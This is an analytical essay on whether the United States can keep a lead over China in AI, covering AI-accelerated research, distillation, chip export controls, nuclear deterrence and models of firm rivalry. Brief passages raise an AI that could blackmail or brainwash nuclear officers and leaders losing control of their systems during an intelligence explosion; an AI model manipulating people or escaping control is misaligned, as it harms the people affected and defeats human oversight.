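This step is weakest in assuming that experiments are the main source of progress and that their results stay with whoever ran them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public model designs and public data sets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. A laboratory that obtains a better data set gains most of the benefit without repeating the work that produced it. The AI Futures Project also accepts that algorithmic secrets leak through published papers, espionage and researchers who change jobs.

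But Patel and Han's models were tiny by frontier standards, and some improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Small experiments would miss most of that gain. A laboratory that copied the design but lacked the computing power for the large run would miss it too, so leaks are less help to a country with few chips than they seem.

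China could also make up for missing chips with more researchers. It graduates about twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States. The AI Futures Project thinks a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference, because researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress only 25 times as fast.

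But the group's own numbers suggest that having two to four times the talent would offset most or all of a compute advantage of 1.5 to two times. If each doubling of talent speeds up research by the same percentage, their numbers put it at about 38 percent, so twice the talent would make progress 1.4 times as fast and four times the talent would make it 1.9 times as fast. The group is more convincing when it doubts that China has more talent at all, since American companies recruit worldwide. Human talent would also matter less if AI took over the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips.

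### When models do the research

AI has already taken over some AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of this work at the company in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a company experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

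Staff at METR, an outside non-profit that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. But estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers also cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

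The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused Anthropic's progress to roughly double in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he or she points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much. That speedup probably came from a new way of training models to reason. Anthropic's speedup looks much the same, so it may have come from the same improvement a year later.

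If that is right, it is evidence against leads compounding. OpenAI's acceleration put it ahead for a while, but its lead did not grow, and Anthropic made a similar jump and overtook it. But both companies are American and had access to good chips, so the episode is weaker evidence of what a company short of compute could do.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts more of METR's conclusion and asks whether AI progress could become self-reinforcing. Better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. Davidson now thinks the effect of better models on research labour is much stronger than it had seemed. A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of compute also rules out the most sceptical views of how much that labour adds to the total effort. But a shortage could still set in later, and Davidson considers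 an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates until it reaches superintelligence, far from inevitable.

Even an intelligence explosion would not necessarily lengthen the time gap between the two countries. If Chinese models are three months behind and models help researchers equally in both countries, Chinese researchers get the help that American researchers had three months earlier, and China stays three months behind however fast both are moving. For the gap to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the follower does not gain by reaching the same level of AI.

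More compute is the most obvious advantage that could widen a lead. If it made American research 1.5 times as fast as China's at every level of capability, an advance that took the United States 12 months would take China 18, and a three-month lead would grow to nine months. If AI then sped up research so much that the next equally large advance took the United States only two months, it would take China three, and the lead would grow by just one more month. Such an acceleration could therefore leave the two countries very far apart in capability but only months apart in time.

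### How much capability three months can hold

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to results from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

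At the old rate, when loss fell by 0.022 a year, a company three months behind had a loss 0.0055 higher than the leader's. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, the same delay makes its loss 0.039 higher, a difference that OpenAI had previously taken 21 months to achieve. To keep the gap at 0.0055, the follower would have to cut its delay from three months to 13 days.

This example assumes that the follower speeds up too. If China instead kept to the old rate for a year while the United States moved at the new one, the frontier gap would be about 11 months. But at its own pace, China would need more than six years to reach the level the United States had reached by then. The frontier gap can't grow by more than a day per day, so it would be slow to show that one country was pulling far ahead.

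These numbers are only illustrative. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The same fall in loss also may not always bring the same gain in ability.

The new rate may not last, either. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly OpenAI catching up to where it should have been. This seems at least as plausible as AI suddenly making research seven times as productive, especially since METR estimated only a doubling for Anthropic.

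### From better models to power

The leader would have to turn its superior models into power before the follower reached the same level. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy new abilities in targeting, drone swarms or finding software flaws within weeks. This is believable for software. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker could have used the same bugs to break in.

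In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that physical weapons would take time to produce and deploy even if an AI designed them. An AI might have a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of small disputes between organisations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who expect military strength to keep depending on large numbers of weapons. Robots could eventually shorten the process, but people would first have to build them.

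A country might also win without fighting, by outgrowing everyone else. If AI raised its growth to 10 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would need almost 17 years to reach half. At 30 percent growth, it would need less than five.

Both calculations assume that nobody else gets the same technology. If China began to grow at 30 percent just one year after the United States did, the American economy would grow by only 26 percent relative to China's, and the ratio would then stay constant. A short head start leads to economic dominance only if growth keeps accelerating, or if the leader uses its early gains to keep the technology from the follower.

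Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. They imagine numbered levels of capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A leader would then need to be many levels ahead, and its rival could prevent this by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. They also point out that a country must control its AI to dominate with it. An intelligence explosion offers the best chance of a huge lead, but its speed also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

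Sam Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, who has similar doubts, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang thinks Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely unless the American advantage were immediately decisive, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, much longer than any current estimate of the AI gap, and it did not allow Washington to dictate terms to Moscow. Roggeveen replies that the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built it first. His example suggests that being first is most valuable to a country already at war.

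### Nuclear retaliation

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes conquest far harder than a comparison of their economies or armies would suggest. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy but which no great power can safely invade, because a few surviving warheads could destroy the invader's cities. Before 1945, a richer country could defeat its rival by building a larger army, and Fearon compares those wars to wrestling matches. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can prevail if it cares more about what is at stake.

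To escape this, a country with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all those launched in return. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would have to hit submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If the rival had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Decoys would make the odds worse. Missiles that change course unpredictably would be similarly hard for a defender to stop, and even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat.

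But AI could weaken these protections, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present as a danger of racing. It might combine intelligence from many sources to locate submarines, missiles and warheads. Fast autonomous weapons might then destroy them, or disable the command systems that would order retaliation.

An attack on command systems seems the more serious threat. The 37 percent figure assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently, but if no launcher can receive an order, the attacker does not have to find them all. Fearon answers that countries can cut command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and use paper code tables that no hacker can reach. He also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but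 he considers such powers fanciful.

Much depends on timing. Fearon expects a threatened country to respond with more decoys, better communications and new hiding places, such as submarines in large inland lakes. Those measures could take years, and he accepts that a first strike might become more promising before they were ready. But the attacker would also need time to build sensors and weapons and to convince its leaders that an untested plan would work. With a lead of less than a year, a cyberattack is the only one of these methods that looks feasible, and a government that tried it would risk losing its own cities if the attack failed.

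Nuclear weapons therefore make a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense unlikely. They do less to prevent one-sided dominance, because a threat of nuclear war is believable only when a country's most important interests are at stake. China could hardly threaten nuclear war over losing foreign customers or access to American chips. Fearon himself thinks AI could help a country take some of a nuclear-armed rival's less important territory.

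Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, warns that governments act on what they believe AI can do, and those beliefs may be wrong. A country that wrongly believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons could attack first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that winning is worth less than most supporters of racing assume. In their table of payoffs, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, which is what each country gets if both hold back. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, since it brings 1 instead of 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so they don't measure how much less victory is worth.

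### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is ahead could also use its lead to be more careful. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. In its view, a large American lead would relieve that pressure and improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and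 rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The six-week delay equals 45 percent of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December, and 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. But it reduced Anthropic's lead, not America's, because OpenAI and Google could carry on. This also limited the safety benefit. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Better security may be the more lasting benefit, since the theft of a model would wipe out much of a lead at once.

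Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time safety requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development enough to steer it, but considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If so, even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be too short, and the United States could not make AI safe without China's cooperation.

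Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, so the evidence can't settle this disagreement. Faster progress makes the problem harder, because three months may now bring much more new capability than they did in 2025, and human researchers still have only three months to understand it. AI could do some of the safety work, but someone would have to check whether that AI was trustworthy.

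Lifland would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The American lead leaves little time for such talks. If all American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept their current pace, the best public Chinese models would catch up in about three months by Raschka's measure.

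## How the country behind can keep pace

China's best models trail America's by months, although China has perhaps a seventh of the computing capacity. It can stay this close because a follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. Chinese companies learn from American papers, employees and products. They also buy, smuggle, rent and make chips, and look for ways to get more out of each one.

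| Channel | What it supplies | What it cannot supply | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research and hired talent | Methods, and people who have used them | Unpublished results, or chips to apply them | More secrecy, and fewer researchers changing countries |
| Espionage | Secret designs or a finished model | Compute to run the model for many users | Better security at the laboratories |
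| Distillation | Selected skills of a model on sale | Its full ability, or anything from unreleased models | Blocking suspicious accounts, or keeping the best models private |
| Smuggled chips | Some of the best hardware | A large and predictable supply | Inspections and prosecutions |
| Rented data centres abroad | The best hardware, without importing it | Control over that hardware | Limits on whom the data centres may serve |
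| Domestic chips | Hardware that no foreign government can withhold | So far, enough quantity or quality | Tighter limits on chipmaking tools and memory |
| More efficient methods | More results from each chip | A lasting edge, if the leader copies them | Very little |

### Learning from the leader

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, comes from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. Chinese companies could read it on the same day as American ones. American companies have since become much more secretive, so experienced staff are probably now a better source of methods than papers.

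Efficient methods spread in both directions. A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to look for them, and some, such as DeepSeek, have published theirs. But American companies can use the same methods on far more chips.

Espionage could close the gap immediately if a thief copied a leading model's parameters. Known cases are less serious. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A stolen model would help only for a while, because the gap would start to reopen when the leader built its next one.

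Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen further. The expensive model has to answer each question only once, because developers can reuse the answer. The researchers warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

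On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much larger accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

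China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no factual or legal basis. According to People's Daily Online's *中国AI企業による米国AIモデル「蒸留」に関する米側のサイバーセキュリティ勧告に商務部がコメント* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry offered talks but promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

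The two sides had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. An American official familiar with those talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' account is detailed, but its dates are a reason for caution. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although those models came out in August and September 2025. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled only 38 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Pretraining a large model usually takes months, so Fable 5's answers could have affected only the later stages of K3's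 training. Those stages matter a lot for coding and reasoning, but Moonshot would have needed a strong model to start from. The timing fits better with distillation being one important factor among several than with it being the core of everything.

Distillation is also hard to stop while American companies sell their models to the public. A single question from a company training a rival model looks much like a question from any other customer. The agencies recommend looking for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers that suspicious accounts receive. Altering answers could hurt honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake. Keeping a model private would work better, but the company would lose the income from selling it.

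### How export controls work

Export controls limit foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets performance limits, and companies need a licence to sell chips above them to China. The bureau can apply a presumption of denial, which means it refuses nearly all applications, or judge each case separately. The controls also cover many chips made in other countries with American technology, so they apply to factories in Taiwan.

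The limits on tools matter at least as much as the limits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the finest circuits, and it cannot sell them to China. Anthropic points to a second shortage, in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI processor with data. Chinese companies cannot yet make this memory on a large scale.

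Some buyers break these rules. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. If the charges are true, the scheme sent China slightly more hardware, by value, than Nvidia sold there under licence in its latest quarter.

Other buyers have stayed within the rules. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

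### The rules from 2025 to the Shenzhen summit

American policy has changed direction several times since the first controls of 2022. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for AI chips in most of the world. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. In April it restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It reversed the restriction in July, and in August it agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

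The next dispute was over the H200, a much stronger chip, though not Nvidia's best. After meeting President Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

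By 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two companies had asked to sell. These figures come from a congressional committee and appear in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

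The latest tightening came on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which had drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China.

A new US rule restricts AI chip exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences to buy advanced chips. The change also formally ends the Biden-era rule, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

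The rule's effect will depend on its exceptions. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers a smaller security threat. But Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance is a social media company, and both are among China's strongest AI developers. Exempting only their shopping and video services would do little harm, but exempting everything they run would leave open the route they reportedly use. The commerce secretary also has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, as Philip Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*. Because the rule works through new exports, it may do little about chips that these data centres already have.

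The day after the rule came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

### Do the controls widen the gap?

Supporters of the controls say China would build better models if it had more American chips. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of compute as a main obstacle and blame the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

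Opponents say the controls give China's chipmakers a protected market. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country". Chinese experts quoted in *Global Times*' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) expect American pressure to hasten the move to domestic chips. Both have an interest in saying so, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and *Global Times* is a state newspaper. But Bessent, who supports the controls, gave the opponents' argument some support when he said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind".

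China began its big chip programmes years before the controls, as Anthropic notes, so low orders do not show that the controls caused its push for self-reliance. Beijing also has reason to continue the programmes even if Washington allows sales, because Washington could change its policy again, as it did several times in 2025 and 2026. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and money, but allowing sales now would not necessarily reverse that gain.

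For the next few years, China's AI chip output depends more on chipmaking tools and memory than on demand. A chipmaker that already sells everything it can make gains little from more customers. In the forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's processing performance falls from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's in a year. Huawei could still be producing more, since that percentage would halve if Huawei doubled its output while Nvidia quadrupled its own. The forecast leaves out other chipmakers, including Cambricon in China and Google and Amazon in the United States.

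American licences could therefore add a great deal to China's supply, even if an H200 could do no more work than one of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips. The licences approved by May covered more chips than the 750,000 that Huawei planned to make in 2026. Strict controls probably widen the gap in the short run. Their long-run effect depends on whether Chinese companies can replace the foreign tools and memory. The controls make this more likely by drawing extra money and engineers to the work. If the companies succeed, Washington will lose most of its ability to limit China's compute.

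### Invention and diffusion

The country behind may not need the best models to keep pace. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gain most from a major technology are those that spread it through their whole economy, and that these are often not the ones that invent it or dominate its newest industry.

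One of Ding's cases is America's rise past Britain in the late nineteenth century. The United States did better at spreading machine tools that cut metal parts to a standard size. Workers could assemble these parts without filing each one to fit, and the method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American scientists were not ahead of European ones at the time, and Ding attributes the spread to America's many ordinary mechanical engineers, who were trained in technical schools and worked to common standards. A theory based on leading industries would instead favour Germany, which led in chemistry and dominated the new synthetic dye industry.

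RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes AI competition as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI. If this is right, being a few months behind the frontier matters little. A factory that needs five years to reorganise its work around AI loses very little by starting with a six-month-old model.

It is less clear that China would win the marathon. Surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict one another, and their more detailed answers do not settle the matter. In the McKinsey survey, 25 percent of respondents in Greater China regularly used AI only for work, compared with 15 percent in North America. But 42 percent of North Americans used it both at work and privately, compared with 31 percent in Greater China. China's clearest lead is in factory robots, but CSIS says Chinese companies have been slow to adopt cloud computing, which makes it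 harder to install and update AI across many offices at once. Ding himself has argued that observers overrate China's technological power because they look at what it invents and not at how widely it uses new technology.

The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI may spread much faster than machine tools did. A company can start using a better model through a software update, without buying a machine or retraining its workers. In the McKinsey survey, the share of organisations using AI rose from 16 to 57 percent in North America and from 19 to 56 percent in Greater China. Anthropic expects governments to start using new military abilities within weeks. AI research needs hardly any diffusion, because a few companies do most of it and can use their own models immediately.

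The dispute is partly about whether the gap in model quality will outgrow the gap in use. Suppose one country has a model that makes a task 10 percent more productive and uses it for 60 percent of its work, for a gain of 6 percent. Its rival has a better model that adds 15 percent but uses it for only 30 percent of its work, so it gains 4.5 percent and is behind. If the better model adds 40 percent instead, the rival gains 12 percent and is far ahead, although it still uses AI half as widely.

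Ding's argument therefore seems strongest for factories, hospitals and public services, where people have to change how they work, and weakest for hacking and AI research. Anthropic partly agrees. It calls intelligence the most important part of the competition but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely.

### When the gap stays bounded

A simple calculation shows how these channels combine. Suppose a model's ability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, and that both countries have the same methods. The leader's compute grows 2.5-fold each year, and better methods triple what each chip can do. The leader's effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year. If it has R times as much compute as the follower, the follower reaches each level later by

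ln R / ln 7.5 years

A follower with half the leader's compute is about four months behind. With a third, it is six to seven months behind, and with a seventh, nearly a year. These lags assume invented growth rates, but the first two are close to the measured frontier gap, and the last is longer than nearly all estimates of it. One would expect this if China concentrates its chips in a few companies, or if distillation and foreign chips make up for part of the shortage.

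The delay stays the same as long as R, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, does. China's compute therefore has to grow as fast as America's, whether the chips are domestic, licensed, rented or smuggled, but it does not have to be as large. The forecast for Huawei and Nvidia implies that the ratio between those two companies doubles every year. If R did the same, the delay would grow by about four months a year.

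For the gap to stay bounded, methods must also keep reaching the follower. Outsiders can't distil a model that a company keeps private. If American companies used their best models only for their own research, Chinese companies would have to rediscover more methods themselves, and the gap could grow even if R stayed the same. Anthropic thinks leading Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models private. That would make it harder for American companies to copy Chinese methods and for outsiders to measure the gap.

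The November 2026 changes will probably widen the gap, because they restrict rented compute when Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s. The effect would take time to appear, since Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have, and models released in the next few months will mostly reflect compute obtained before the rules changed.

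## What competition between firms suggests

Economists have long studied whether the leader in a contest between two firms tends to pull away or the follower tends to catch up. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, called this the Avis question, after the car rental company that advertised itself as number two and trying harder. He thought any single model's answer was useless by itself, because so many influences affect the outcome, but a good model can isolate one of them. Several of those influences also affect the United States and China.

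### When the follower gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a small lead is enough to make a rival quit. In one of its models, two firms must complete the same number of research steps, and the first to finish gets a patent. In each period a firm can rest, take one step, or sprint (take two steps at more than twice the cost). Each firm knows what its rival did in earlier periods but not what it is doing now. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

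For example, suppose the patent is worth 10, a single step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3. If the firms are level with two steps to go, both sprint. Each pays 3 for an even chance of winning 10, so each expects to make 2. A firm with no rival would take the two steps one at a time and make 8.

When the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the follower can tie only if it sprints while the leader takes a single step. The follower would sprint if it knew the leader would take a single step, and quit if it knew the leader would sprint, so both act unpredictably. Each sprints 40 percent of the time; otherwise, the leader takes a single step and the follower quits. On average, the leader makes 7 and the follower makes nothing.

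A follower that is two steps behind quits immediately. For example, if it has four steps left and the leader has two, it can spend 3 on a sprint, but it will still be one step behind, where its average payoff is zero.

In the model, the follower quits because it cannot get ahead. If firms learn about each other's work twice as quickly, a follower quits once it is more than half a step behind, and if they learn instantly, it quits when it is behind at all. But if luck decides who makes an early breakthrough, a follower may jump ahead, and that chance can make it worth staying in the race.

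Chinese companies are months behind their American rivals but have not quit. A company with a slightly weaker AI model still finds customers, unlike the runner-up in a patent race, who gets nothing. A new training method could also put a Chinese company in front, and its American rivals might not know in advance because they cannot see what it is training.

### When the gap grows and when it closes

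*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) studies a contest in which two firms' profits depend on the current gap between them, rather than on a single prize. It finds that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. Suppose the leader earns 9 and the follower 1, but price competition would leave each with only 3 if they drew level. The leader would lose 6 if its rival caught up, while the follower would gain only 2, so the leader has more reason to work hard. If each would instead earn 6 when level, the leader would lose 3 and the follower would gain 5, so the follower has more reason to work hard.

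This is only a tendency. In some of the simulations, the follower works harder even though every other influence favours the leader, because the patterns of effort and of the market reinforce each other.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that have fixed research budgets and choose only what to work on. A follower that copies the leader's approach succeeds and fails when the leader does, so it never catches up. The follower therefore often tries something else, even if it is less promising, and on average falls further behind. A leader that is far ahead would like to copy the follower to protect its lead. American companies can do this whenever a Chinese company publishes an efficient new method.

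Copying by the follower has opposing effects on research. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) assumes that a follower must draw level before it can take the lead. In the simplest version of its model, where a lead never exceeds one step, firms do the most research when they are level, because each wants to get ahead. Copying makes them level more often, but it also makes a lead less valuable, because the lead won't last.

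Their formulas show how these effects balance. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, catching up adds a third as much profit as pulling ahead, and profits are such that two level firms would each advance every two years on average without copying. Without copying, the firms are level about 20 percent of the time. If copying alone would bring a follower level in five years on average, they are level 34 percent of the time, and the best technology improves 17 percent faster than without copying. If copying takes only six months on average, they are level 93 percent of the time, but the best technology improves 35 percent more slowly than without copying.

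By this reasoning, some distillation could keep the two countries close in AI and push American companies to work harder. If distillation became too easy, those companies would have less reason to pay to develop the next model.

| Condition | Leader tends to pull away | Contest tends to last | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second place | Worth little | Worth nearly as much as first | Weaker models find many buyers |
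| Copying | Hard | Fairly easy | Fairly easy while the best models are on sale |
| Overtaking | Impossible if the leader keeps working | Possible with a new method | Possible, but harder with few chips |
| News of the rival's work | Immediate | Delayed | Delayed |
| Combined payoff | Higher when the two are far apart | Higher when they are level | Disputed |

Most of these conditions favour a lasting contest, but two could change quickly. Copying would become harder if American companies stopped selling their best models, and second place would lose much of its value if AGI brought a decisive advantage.

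### Airliners, phones and video recorders

Airbus began as a consortium of European companies with government support, and it delivered its first four airliners in 1974. In 1999 it delivered 294, about a third of its combined total with Boeing, which delivered 620. In 2018 Airbus delivered 800 and Boeing 806, and from 2015 to 2024 Airbus delivered 57 percent of the combined total.

European governments supported Airbus until it could compete. Boeing later faced a crisis when regulators grounded its 737 MAX after two crashes, and cancellations exceeded new orders in 2019 and 2020. Deliveries of the plane fell to 27 in 2020 but recovered to 440 in 2025. Boeing survived partly because its customers could not easily switch to Airbus, which already had several years of orders to fill. An airline that changes manufacturer also has to retrain its crews.

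Companies with less support did worse. Lockheed stopped making airliners, and Canada's Bombardier gave up control of its new jet to Airbus. China's state-owned Comac has about 1,000 orders for its C919, mostly from Chinese airlines. Comac may be a better guide than Airbus to Chinese AI chips, because a protected home market can keep a manufacturer in business even if few foreigners buy its products.

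The contest between Android and iOS has lasted because Google and Apple make money in different ways. Google lets other manufacturers use Android and earns money from advertising and apps, while Apple sells expensive phones. Android's share of smartphone sales rose from about 4 percent in 2009 to about 66 percent in 2012. Apple's share also rose, from about 14 to 19 percent, as both took customers from older systems. Android now runs roughly 70 percent of the world's smartphones and iOS nearly all the rest.

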